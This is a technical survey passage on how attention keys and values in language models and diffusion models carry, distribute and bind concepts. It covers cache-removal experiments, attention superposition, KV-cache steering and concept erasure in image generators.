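| Early keys and late values | Yes |
| Early values and late keys | No |

The division came halfway through the layers, except in the Qwen models, where it had to come two thirds of the way through. Both mosaics contain many averaged vectors, so averaging alone does not explain why the second failed. The results show that the models can work with a name in the key at one stage and in the value at another. They also make it unlikely that the keys alone or the values alone hold names in a form that works for every step.

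Next, Qin and colleagues progressively removed names from the remaining keys and values, starting with those that mattered least according to a gradient-based estimate. In Gemma 3 27B, performance on family-tree questions did not begin to fall clearly until only about 200 keys or values, roughly 1% of the total, still contained names. They measured the decline on the same prompts that guided the removal, so the number may be too low for other prompts. At some points in the process, the vectors they had kept and the ones they had averaged could each support the answers alone, so the small set is sufficient but not necessary.

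Changing these pairs in an otherwise intact cache gives better evidence that the model uses them. When the late values that carried Alice's name were replaced with those for Daisy, from the other family, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. These answers are inconsistent because the model finds Alice's role for the first question through keys that the edit didn't change, but has to retrieve a name from the edited values for the second.

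For the same text, whether names have to be in the values depends on the question. Gemma 3 27B could still answer yes-or-no questions when no value contained names. For "Is Carol's grandmother Alice?", the model can look up both people's roles and compare them without retrieving a name. After the gradual removal, names remained in 143 keys and only 16 values. Replacing the keys for Alice with those for Daisy made the model answer "yes" both to "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and to "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?"

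Replacing Alice's values with Daisy's also adds a new name to the cache, so it changes more than the pairing. We could change only the pairing by exchanging the relevant values of Alice and Carol. The model should then name Carol as Beth's mother but still name Beth as Alice's daughter. The earlier filter-head experiment made a similar change by exchanging the keys of two items in a list, and the model usually picked the other item.

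### Roles and fillers

Theories of how networks could represent symbols often use the terms "role" and "filler". In "Alice owns the box", the owner is a role and Alice is its filler. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that queries and keys represent roles and values represent fillers. In this account, a query specifies a role, and the head attends to tokens whose keys match that role and returns their fillers. The residual stream adds up the results of many such lookups.

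The proposal builds on vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. These architectures bind a role to a filler with an operation such as entry-by-entry multiplication, and store several bound pairs by adding the resulting vectors. Dhayalkar expects attention to resemble this most closely when keys are nearly perpendicular and each query attends to few tokens. The resemblance should be weaker when heads perform several functions at once, attend broadly, or read vectors in which roles and fillers have already mixed.

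The comparison follows from the mathematics of linear attention. Schlag and colleagues note that the roles and fillers in Smolensky's older theory of binding by outer products translate directly into keys and values. For softmax attention, Dhayalkar offers what he calls a conceptual synthesis. It is based on the form of the attention equation, which is the same for every head, so it can't show which concepts a trained model's keys represent.

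The experiments by Qin and colleagues support only half of the proposal. Their late-layer pairs have a role in the key and a name in the value, as Dhayalkar suggests, but their early-layer pairs have the reverse. Calling whatever a key contains a "role", including Alice's name in the early layers, would make the proposal true by definition, and it could not then be used to predict what keys contain.

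The outer-product description is also more symmetrical than attention. If W is the sum of v kᵀ in our example, W times Alice's key gives red, and Wᵀ times the value for red gives Alice's key. A standard head can only look up values by their keys, because it never compares its query with the values. To find both Alice's colour and the owner of the red box, a model needs two suitable key-value pairs, perhaps in different heads or layers. This would explain why Qin and colleagues could implant a relation that the model reported in only one direction.

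### Is the binding already in the residual vector?

A sceptic could argue that the pairing of keys and values explains nothing new. Both vectors are projections of the same residual vector, so if the residual vector at "red" already contains "Alice", the two were bound before the head computed the key or the value. Most of the evidence comes from changing residual vectors, which fits this account.

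It is correct about where the information in a pair comes from, but "in the residual vector" can mean two things. The vector might have a separate feature for the combination "red and owned by Alice", in which case a value could carry the whole fact and the model would not need a key containing the owner. Or the vector might contain "Alice" and "red" as two independent parts added together.

If the parts are independent, the binding depends on keeping the tokens separate. Suppose each residual vector consists of two numbers for the owner followed by two for the colour. For "Alice red, Bob blue", the vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). For "Alice blue, Bob red", they are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), so a head that averaged the two tokens equally would lose the relation. A head that computes keys from the first two numbers and values from the last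 two can select Alice's token and return her colour.

The replacement experiments favour independent parts, at least in these tasks. Transplanting Eve's vectors did not carry over Daisy as her mother, and transplanting a country's vectors did not carry over the person from its original context. In both cases, the transplanted item took on the relations of its new context.

The residual vector alone also does not determine which questions the model can answer. A vector that contains a name and a role could produce a key with the name and a value with the role, or the reverse. These allow lookups in opposite directions, and the head's weights determine which is available. When Qin and colleagues replaced Beth's residual vectors with Eve's, answers changed both for questions about Eve and for the question about Alice's daughter. When they changed only the values for Alice, answers changed in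 only one direction.

Binding can also begin with attention rather than in the residual vector. In the first layer, the vector at "red" contains nothing about Alice, and only attention can bring information about her there. In Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues found the ordering IDs of characters and containers at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and at the drink's token in layers 33 to 38. This transfer between tokens must have used keys and values. Replacing those keys and values separately, in the layers where the transfer takes place, would show which of them the model uses to build the binding, as opposed to reading it later.

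## How concepts are spread over dimensions, heads and tokens

In the simplest version of the box example, one token's key contained the owner and its value contained the colour. A trained model may instead spread a concept over several dimensions of one key or value, over several heads or layers, or over several tokens. Researchers call all three "distributed", but each needs its own measurement. A concept can also be spread out in one sense and concentrated in another. For example, "red" might occupy one direction in each key but appear in the keys of fifty heads.

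### Counting dimensions, heads and tokens

To measure how widely a concept is spread over dimensions, we should count the directions a probe needs rather than the coordinates, because the coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose fruits have the key (5, 0) and all other tokens have (0, 0). Rotating the head's keys and queries can turn (5, 0) into (3, 4), but a probe still needs only one direction. To count directions, we can train a probe, remove the direction it uses, and train a new probe on what is left, repeating this until the probe does no better than its control. This count may include directions that the model does not use.

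When a head has to match more features than it has dimensions, some of them must share directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports how small trained heads with 5 dimensions matched 5 to 10 pairs of features. The pairs with the largest effect on the scores each had their own direction, while the extra pairs mostly shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish the features that shared this direction and sometimes matched a feature with the wrong partner.

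We measure how widely a concept is spread over heads by counting the heads an experimenter must change to change the model's answer. The filter-head experiment needed to change 79, though a better search might find a smaller set. Under grouped-query attention, several of these heads may read the concept from the same key.

We measure the spread over tokens by counting how many tokens' keys and values we can remove before the answer changes. Some measurements combine more than one kind of spread. For example, the roughly 1% of keys and values that Qin and colleagues found sufficient is a share of the total across all heads, layers and tokens.

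### Functions split between heads

Attention superposition is the spread of one function over several heads, so that no single head shows what the function is. Usually each of those heads also takes part in other functions. The AI company Anthropic first illustrated the idea with rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head that reads the 0 writes the same thing in both cases, as with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can follow both rules:

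- The first head always attends to the current token. It predicts 4 at a 1 and 5 at a 2.
- The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output.

A 0 in the text affects the prediction only through its key, which draws the second head's attention away from the current token. The 0's value adds nothing to that head's output. Looking only at the first head would wrongly suggest that the model predicts 4 after every 1.

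Two heads are enough for many such rules, so Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* objected more strongly that the model had simply divided the task in a way the researchers had not thought of. In practice, though, trained models did not divide the rules so neatly, and each head implemented some of them.

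The post describes a case where the answer appears only in the sum of two heads. The text contains two numbers from 1 to 4, and the model must output a token assigned to that pair, regardless of order. Each head has its own ranking of the numbers and attends to whichever of the two ranks higher. When the text contains 3 and 4, the heads behave as follows.

| Head | Order of preference | Attends to | Pairs it supports |
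|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 3 and 1, 3 and 3, 3 and 4 |
| Second | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 4 and 2, 4 and 3, 4 and 4 |

The first head attends to 3 only when there is no 2, so it can leave out the pair of 3 and 2. Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets support from both heads. The task doesn't require this split, because a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with more functions than heads. The researchers generated five "true" heads, each with a random attention pattern A_f and a value-output matrix V_f, and trained two heads to imitate their combined output. Each of the two heads uses a weighted sum of the five patterns and, with the same weights, a weighted sum of the five matrices. If m_f is the pair of weights that true head f has in the two heads, and X contains the residual vectors, their combined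 output (before a final ReLU) is

Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f X V_g

Only the terms with f = g are wanted. In the others, the model moves the information of one true head along the attention pattern of another. To avoid this interference, all five vectors m_f would have to be perpendicular to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions. If they were spaced evenly around a circle, the dot products would be about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. The learned arrangement strongly resembled the one found earlier for features in superposition, but it mostly disappeared when the matrices V_f were dense, perhaps because interference then affects many more dimensions.

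The toy model combines finished attention patterns, and its weights can be negative. A real head must compute its pattern from queries and keys through a softmax, which never gives a negative weight. The result therefore suggests how heads could share what they write, but not how their keys could support the mixed patterns.

### Superposition in trained models

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report several attempts to find superposition in trained language models. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

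Their most successful tool, the multitoken transcoder, imitates an attention layer with a large set of features. Each feature has a strength at every earlier token. The transcoder moves these strengths to later tokens using a weighted sum of the real heads' attention patterns, then writes them along a fixed direction. They trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version that limited each feature to one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often.

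This is evidence that functions are spread over heads, but it doesn't show that they are split between them. If two heads with different attention patterns each carried a complete copy of a feature, the single-head version would also need two features where the ordinary version needs one.

Their evidence that concepts are spread over layers is ambiguous in a similar way. They trained sparse autoencoders on the values of layer 4, the values of layer 10, and both together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active entries as the two separate ones combined. But the residual stream carries features from layer to layer, so the same feature may appear in the values of both layers. The joint autoencoder could then use one entry where the separate ones use two, which would also halve the number of active entries.

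Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether researchers can study what a head moves separately from where the head moves it. They trained features only to rebuild the residual stream, then passed these features through single heads. The results were harder to interpret than those of transcoders that learned both together. The error was also similar or substantially higher, except when very few features were active. They conclude that what a head moves is probably linked to where the head moves it. If so, a dictionary learned from values alone may miss units that only make sense together with the attention pattern.

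Two of their approaches did not work well. The first replaced an attention layer with a much wider one made of many simple heads. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the results were still messy, and the researchers could not solve the training problems. The second tried to explain the attention pattern by pairing each query feature with one key feature. Each feature was a single direction, and the pairs could not match the real patterns closely with a reasonably small number of active features. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand features, however many there were in total. These were induction features, which help a model repeat earlier text, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already appeared. The researchers suspect that single directions are too simple and have moved on to pairs with several dimensions.

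The transcoders reuse the attention patterns of the original heads, so they can show which tokens a feature connects but not which parts of the keys produced the connection.

### Replacing heads with thousands of sparse ones

*Gated Attention Blocks* earlier trained a modified attention layer that gave each spread-out function in a toy dataset its own head. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a wide replacement layer to reproduce the output of the original attention layer in two pretrained language models. Each of their sparse heads reads one number from a token and writes it along one direction. For each token, only the heads with the largest results contribute to the output.

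| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Sparse heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Sparse heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |

The replacement recovered several kinds of head that other researchers had described, often in more specialised versions. One sparse head performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two original heads in Pythia-160M. In a test where GPT-4o explained heads and predicted their activity, sparse heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, scoring significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3.

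In Llama-3.1-8B, six sparse heads carry the two numbers in "36+62=" to the last token. For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The number is therefore spread over three heads, none of which identifies it alone.

He and colleagues also traced each sparse head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads, counting how many were needed to account for 90% of its output. About half of the sparse heads needed one original head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The main text puts the share of sparse heads spread over several original heads at about 25%, while the appendix puts it at about half. The lower figure would fit if it included only sparse heads that need three or more.

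These shares describe the replacement, which in one comparison left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. Most of the sparse heads also stayed inactive. The method treats each layer separately, so it cannot recover a function spread over several layers.

Values can apparently be broken into single numbers, but keys are harder to reduce. When He and colleagues gave the sparse heads' queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original model, performance fell sharply, even though the total parameter count stayed the same. They therefore kept the full size and let groups of sparse heads share their query and key matrices. This is consistent with the trouble Jermyn and colleagues had with single directions. A one-dimensional key can rank the earlier tokens in only one order or its reverse, depending on the sign of the query. An induction head has to find whichever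 token followed the last occurrence of the current word, so it needs a different ranking for each word. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) addresses the same limit theoretically and argues that dividing relations among several heads reduces interference between them.

### Autoencoders on the combined output

Before these replacement layers, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the outputs of attention layers in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They concatenated the outputs of all heads in a layer, before applying W_O, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Each dictionary entry has one slice per head, and they used the relative norms of the slices to estimate how much each head contributes. They inspected the top ten entries for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have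 several unrelated roles.

We cannot tell from these autoencoders whether the keys or the values contained a concept, because their input is already the weighted sum Σ a_i v_i. A value of 2 with an attention weight of 0.5 gives the same result as a value of 1 with a weight of 1. Kissane and colleagues can trace an entry back to individual tokens, but only by holding the attention weights fixed, which leaves out how the keys produced them. The slice lengths also depend on the scale of each head's values, which is as arbitrary as the scale of its keys.

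### Removing tokens from the cache

One way to test how concepts are spread over tokens is to remove keys and values and see when the model stops answering correctly. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did this with five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They removed between 10% and 90% of the cached keys and values, choosing those that an existing method predicted would receive the least attention. The questions were about invented people and things, so the models had to rely on the text.

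They distinguish three conditions for a correct answer. Information is retained if it is still in the cache, accessible if some sequence of attention steps leads from the question to it, and utilised if the model uses it when answering. Information can be retained without being accessible because each head may keep different tokens, so a fact may survive in a head that the question's tokens never use to look it up.

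On short biographies, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept F1 scores above 90% until about 40% of the cache had been removed. When removal neared 90%, the rate of invented answers rose sharply in all five models. Questions that required combining phrases from different parts of the text failed earliest and most erratically, as we would expect if their answers depend on several tokens at once.

To explain the sharp rise, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured the share of answer tokens that had disappeared from every head. If an answer has two tokens, and one survives in a single head while the other survives in none, this share is 50%. It correlated strongly with the rate of invented answers. They also prove that if a token can be reached through k separate heads, and survives in each independently with probability p, the chance that at least one route remains is at least

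1 − (1 − p)^k

With eight heads, this is 99.6% when half of the entries survive, 90% when a quarter survive and 57% when a tenth survive. A large margin can therefore disappear quickly without an abrupt change in the model. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe a phase transition at around 90% compression, but this was the highest level they tested, so they cannot distinguish a sudden transition from a curve that gets steeper.

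The formula also assumes that heads lose tokens independently. *ProxyAttn* (2025) found that in long texts, heads attend to largely the same tokens, particularly in deeper layers. If this leads a removal method to discard the same tokens in every head, the chance of survival is only p, however many heads there are.

Some answers failed even though at least one head had kept their tokens. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute this to rigidity, meaning that when many heads concentrate on the same token, the model has few alternatives if that token disappears. They did not test this explanation by changing how much the heads agree. Their measure also counts a token as surviving if any head keeps it, so the head needed for the answer may have lost it.

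Linear probe scores did not always match the accuracy of the answers. The probes read the residual stream and predicted the type of the answer, such as "person" or "location". Their scores could fall early, while the answers remained correct, and some stayed high near 90% removal, when the answers failed. These high scores are weaker evidence that the model retained information without using it, because the type of an answer often follows from the question. A probe can learn that "who" calls for a person without any trace of the person's name.

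These removals took away keys and values together, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, draw a distinction that could help. If we set only a token's value to zero, its key still receives its share of the attention. If we remove the whole entry, that share is redistributed among the other tokens. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 1, 0 and 1 along some direction, so the output is 0.7. Setting the first value to zero lowers the output to 0.2. Removing the entry raises the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and gives an output of 0.4. These two results differ by 0.2 because the first key still receives attention when only its value is set to zero. Nobody seems to have compared the two removals to locate a concept.

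Gu and colleagues also found that heads differ in how many tokens they need. They kept a quarter of the cache in Qwen3-0.6B, with more tokens for heads whose attention was more widely spread. This raised the RULER score from 58.9 to 67.6, compared with 70.0 for the full cache. When they assigned the same unequal token counts to the wrong heads, the score fell to 57.1.

### Copies, pieces and compensation

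A concept may look distributed only because the model has several copies of it, or because later layers make up for what an experimenter removes. Removing one part at a time cannot show whether the concept is really distributed, so we also need to keep one part and remove the rest. The possibilities for two heads, A and B, are as follows.

| Arrangement | Remove only A | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|
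| Each has a complete copy | Answer survives | Answer survives |
| Each has a necessary piece | Answer fails | Answer fails |
| B takes over only when A is missing | Answer survives | Answer survives |

The toy model with pairs of numbers belongs in the second row, since neither head's output identifies the pair on its own. The names that Qin and colleagues averaged out of the cache seem to belong in the first row, since at some points either set of vectors was enough. The models are also robust to moderate cache removal, which again suggests copies, at least across heads.

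Attention heads that seem redundant may still do different jobs. GPT-2 Small has several such induction heads, and Kissane and colleagues found that some respond mainly when a long stretch of text repeats, while others respond to short repetitions. An experimenter who tests only one kind of repetition could easily mistake a specialised head for a redundant one.

We cannot distinguish the first and third rows of the table unless we prevent later parts of the model from reacting to the removal. With those reactions blocked, removing A should have a large effect if A normally performs the function and B takes over only when A is missing. He and colleagues used a method of this kind, called path patching, to find the sparse heads behind particular tasks. They removed a head's output but let the change spread only through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers, so no later attention head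 could compensate for it. Feed-forward layers still could, and therefore even this method may underestimate what a head does.

The timing matters when a token is removed from the cache, because later tokens may already have copied its information. Gu and colleagues note that such copying is incomplete, and that an isolated fact such as a password may exist only in its original entries. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues argue that a model must guess when the answer has been erased, assuming that no remaining token contains a copy. We could test this assumption by removing the answer's tokens either immediately after the model has read them or after it has read the whole text. If the model can answer only after the late removal, later tokens must have copied the fact.

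## Reading, steering and removing concepts through the cache

The experiments above changed keys and values to find out what a model uses. Similar changes also have practical uses, such as making a model reason step by step or stopping an image generator from imitating an artist. Keys and values affect a head's output in different ways, so it should matter which we read or change, but few studies have compared the two directly.

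### Choosing what to read

The vectors we need depend on the question we want to answer.

| Question | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Why did this token attend to that one? | The key together with the query that scored it |
| What did the earlier token pass on? | Its value after W_O, times its attention weight |
| Which colour goes with which owner? | Each key together with the value at the same token |
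| Could someone recover the text from the cache? | All keys and values in every layer |

A company might want an alarm that goes off when its assistant is about to reveal a customer's password. A detector trained on cached keys and values can at best show that the text contains a password. Whether the model uses the password depends on later tokens' queries, which are not in the cache, so the alarm also needs those queries, or the vector a_i W_O v_i that each of the password's tokens adds to the residual stream.

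A detector trained on only the keys or only the values can miss a concept held in the other. In the panel task with Qwen3-VL-8B, a detector on what the chosen heads pass on could find the panel's location but miss its shape, which those heads read from the keys. If two customers' account numbers are swapped in a text, separate detectors on the keys and the values may both miss it, because only the pairing of customers with numbers has changed.

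Detectors that read the whole cache can work well. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) used cached keys and values in a method for choosing between a model's lines of reasoning, and classification was at least as good as with the model's hidden states. This result doesn't show whether the keys or the values are more useful.

A detector's output on the cache also poorly predicts where the model attends. In the two models that Zhou and colleagues studied, image regions with more decodable content tended to receive slightly less attention, with correlations of −0.07 and −0.09.

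### Attention weights as explanations

Dinh and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain a model's answer, although the weights are easy to record and people often treat them as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights are not explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation. One reason for caution is that a token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but their values have lengths of 0.1 and 5 after W_O, the second token adds a vector more than five times as long as the first. The weights also don't show why the head attended to a token. Query-key attribution, which divides a score among pairs of features, can explain that, but we still need the values to find out what the head passed on.

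### Adding a concept vector to the cache

Steering means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. The usual method compares prompts that show the desired behaviour with similar prompts that don't. If k⁺ and v⁺ are the key and value at a chosen token in a prompt of the first kind, and k⁻ and v⁻ are those in its counterpart, the steering vectors are the average differences over many pairs:

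s_K = mean(k⁺ − k⁻),  s_V = mean(v⁺ − v⁻)

We then add them to a token in the cache of a new prompt, with separate strengths c_K and c_V:

k′ = k + c_K s_K,  v′ = v + c_V s_V

If a head gives the edited token an attention weight of a, the value edit adds c_V a W_O s_V to the head's output. With a strength of c_V = 6 and a weight of a = 0.1, it adds 0.6 W_O s_V, even if nothing in the text resembles the concept. The key edit changes the token's attention score by c_K (q · s_K) / √d_head, so its effect depends on the query. It can only change the proportions in which the head mixes the existing values.

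In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used this method to make models reason step by step. Both prompts in each pair contained solved examples, but only one included the reasoning. The researchers edited the cache at the last token of the prompt, once in every layer, before the model began its answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday common sense (CSQA) and physical common sense (PIQA).

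| Method | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | CSQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 83.1% | 76.3% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| Prompt to think step by step | 85.0% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 81.6% |
| Vector added to residual stream | 84.6% | 76.5% | 73.3% | 80.3% |
| Cache steering | 85.6% | 75.8% | 75.3% | 82.9% |

Across six models and these four tests, cache steering raised accuracy in 20 of 24 cases when the model always chose the most probable token, but in only 14 of 24 when it sampled its answers. The effect on style was clearer. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens. In a test with 20 questions, vectors made from "if … then" reasoning produced that structure in 95% of a small model's answers, though a less common format appeared in only 15%.

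These results come almost entirely from steering values. In the settings Belitsky and colleagues list, the key strength is zero for nearly every combination of model and task. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, key strengths between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, with the best accuracy, 56.4%, at 0.3. Value strength mattered more. Accuracy fell from 55.0% at a strength of 6 to below 52% beyond 8, worse than the 53.7% without steering. They did not test keys alone, so the study shows that steering through values works, but not that it works better than steering through keys.

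### Why adding vectors to keys can fail

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, found a large difference between keys and values. He used pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and one careless, to make two models write more careful code. At a strength of 1, only 27% of the outputs were valid code when he included the keys in the edit, but all were valid when he changed only the values. On a simple 0–9 score for careful coding, the best value strengths raised Qwen3-8B from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama-3.1-8B from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80. The test had only 15 coding tasks.

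Pustovit attributes the failure with keys to rotary encoding, which rotates keys by an angle that depends on their position but leaves values unrotated. Suppose we compute a key difference at position 100 and add it to a key at position 103. In the pair of coordinates that rotates fastest, the difference is off by 3 radians, or 172 degrees, so the edit pushes that part of the key in almost exactly the wrong direction.

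If this explanation is right, key steering fails because of how keys are formatted in the cache, and the failure is little evidence about which concepts they contain. We could test this by undoing the rotation before computing the differences, then rotating the average difference to the position of the token we want to edit. If key steering still fails, there must be another cause, such as the sensitivity of the softmax.

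Value steering can also interfere with other uses of the cache. Pustovit steered Qwen3-8B towards a formal style while it answered questions from supplied text. Accuracy stayed at 73% up to a steering strength of 0.7, but fell to 40.5% at a strength of 2.

### Comparison with the residual stream

Most steering methods add a vector to the residual stream. This changes the token's key and value together, so we can't set the strength of each change separately. It also affects the token's query, its feed-forward computation and all later layers, whereas a cache edit changes only what later tokens read.

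Belitsky and colleagues argue that this makes cache steering more stable, because the model doesn't recompute the edited token and the change can't build up from layer to layer. This is true of the edited token, but new tokens read its value, and their residual vectors then carry the effect into later layers and into the cache.

Cache steering was more accurate than residual steering in 19 of the 24 cases. It was also faster, taking about 10 milliseconds per token rather than 15. However, the cache method changed all layers at one token, while the residual method changed one middle layer at every generated token. The researchers also tried only three strengths and a few layers for the residual method. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the advantage comes from editing values, editing every layer or editing only once.

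### Emphasising part of a prompt

If the information is already in the prompt and the model just gives it too little weight, editing keys is the more obvious choice. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, developed a method for this called SEKA. They recorded the keys of answer tokens with no question, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. For each head, a singular value decomposition finds the directions most strongly shared by the keys without a question and the keys with the relevant one. If P is the projection onto these directions, the main edit to each highlighted token's key is

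k′ = k + g P k

where g sets the strength. A second term, which uses the irrelevant questions, has the same form. The method edits only heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions.

For example, if P keeps only the first coordinate and g = 0.5, the key (3, 1) becomes (4.5, 1). Its dot product with the query (2, 0) rises from 6 to 9, but with the query (−2, 0) it falls from −6 to −9. The edit amplifies any existing match or mismatch along the chosen directions, so it can reduce attention to a highlighted token. This may be why one combination of model and task worked best with a negative g.

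Li and colleagues tested SEKA on prompts that give an old fact, then a new one, and ask a question about it. They highlighted the new fact and measured how often the model followed it. As a control, they replaced the learned directions with random ones in the chosen heads.

| Edit to the keys | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| Random directions | 95.0% | 63.1% |
| Learned directions | 99.0% | 98.9% |

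In Qwen3-4B, random directions gave more than 90% of the improvement. Most of the effect in that model therefore came from enlarging the highlighted keys in suitable heads, so the improvement is weak evidence that the learned directions represent relevance. In Gemma3-12B, the learned directions mattered much more.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, provide the most direct comparison of keys and values. Their method finds directions that distinguish relevant from irrelevant questions and applies the same kind of edit to keys, values or both. They highlighted parts of biographies and asked models for the person's occupation.

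| Edited vectors | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 76.2% |
| Values | 82.4% | 79.2% |
| Keys | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| Keys and values | 92.4% | 89.1% |

The choice between editing keys and values clearly matters on this task, probably because this kind of value edit only rescales part of what a token already passes on. If a token has 5% of the attention, making its value vector 10% longer raises its contribution from 0.05 to 0.055 times the original value. A key edit that adds 2 to the token's attention score raises its attention from 5% to 28%. A stronger value edit might do better, so the size of the gap depends partly on the chosen edit strengths.

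In Ge and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on this task, adding value edits to key edits didn't reduce the loss of fluency. The fluency score was 4.64 without steering, 4.67 with value edits alone, 4.13 with key edits alone and 4.12 with both. They still recommend adding value steering when the quality of the text matters most, because they say it reduces this loss. In other tests, adding value edits to key edits improved Gemma3-4B's score for rewriting pronouns from 89.1% to 90.2%, but lowered Gemma3-12B's score for following new facts from 98.9% to 93.4%.

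They also use the size of the changes in keys and values between relevant and irrelevant questions to judge how much each contributes. As explained earlier, these sizes depend on arbitrary scales, so the accuracies are better evidence.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To follow a written prompt, it uses cross-attention, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the prompt. If c is the vector for a word in the prompt, its key is W_K c and its value is W_V c. Changing the matrices W_K and W_V therefore changes what the image can receive from the word.

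Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new matrices directly, without training. To erase an artist's style, they make the artist's name c_i produce the key and value of a more general word c_i*, such as "art", while other concepts c_j keep theirs. For each matrix, they choose the W that minimises

Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

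The solution is

W = (Σ_i W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

Stable Diffusion's image quality suffered only after more than 100 artists were erased. A score for how well images match their captions fell from 31.3 in the original model to 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500.

Later methods refine the same approach. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, which changes only the layers and heads most responsible for a concept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation several times and produces a sparse matrix.

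The method redirects a name, but other inputs may still produce the old keys and values. Suppose W_old is the identity matrix, the artist's name is (1, 0), the replacement is (0.6, 0.8) and we want to preserve (0, 1). The edited matrix has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1). It sends the name to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, but it also sends the input (1.67, −1.33) to about (1, 0), which is what the name used to produce. In a real model, one input would have to recover suitable keys and values in many layers at once, so an exact recovery may be impossible, but an approximate one could be enough.

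### Erased or hard to reach

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten kinds of object and three art styles in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They searched for text vectors that would make an edited model produce the erased concept. In another test, the original model performed the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the image. The table shows how often a classifier detected the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that should have survived.

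| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | After input search | Completing an image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Unified Concept Editing and ESD-x change only cross-attention, while ESD-u trains the wider image network. Gradient ascent trains the model to be less likely to generate images of the concept. All four methods seem to work with ordinary prompts, but the other tests suggest that the two cross-attention methods mostly block the usual way of reaching the concept and leave the model able to draw it. Gradient ascent does much better on both tests but also damages unrelated concepts.

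As with probes, the search in these tests may itself supply some of the missing information. A text vector optimised to produce a Van Gogh could encode the style even if the model no longer contains it. An image that the original model has worked on for 10 steps may already contain the outline of the object. The low scores for gradient ascent show that the tests don't succeed with every model, but the model trained that way is also worse at drawing other things. A better control would be a model trained from the start without images of the concept.

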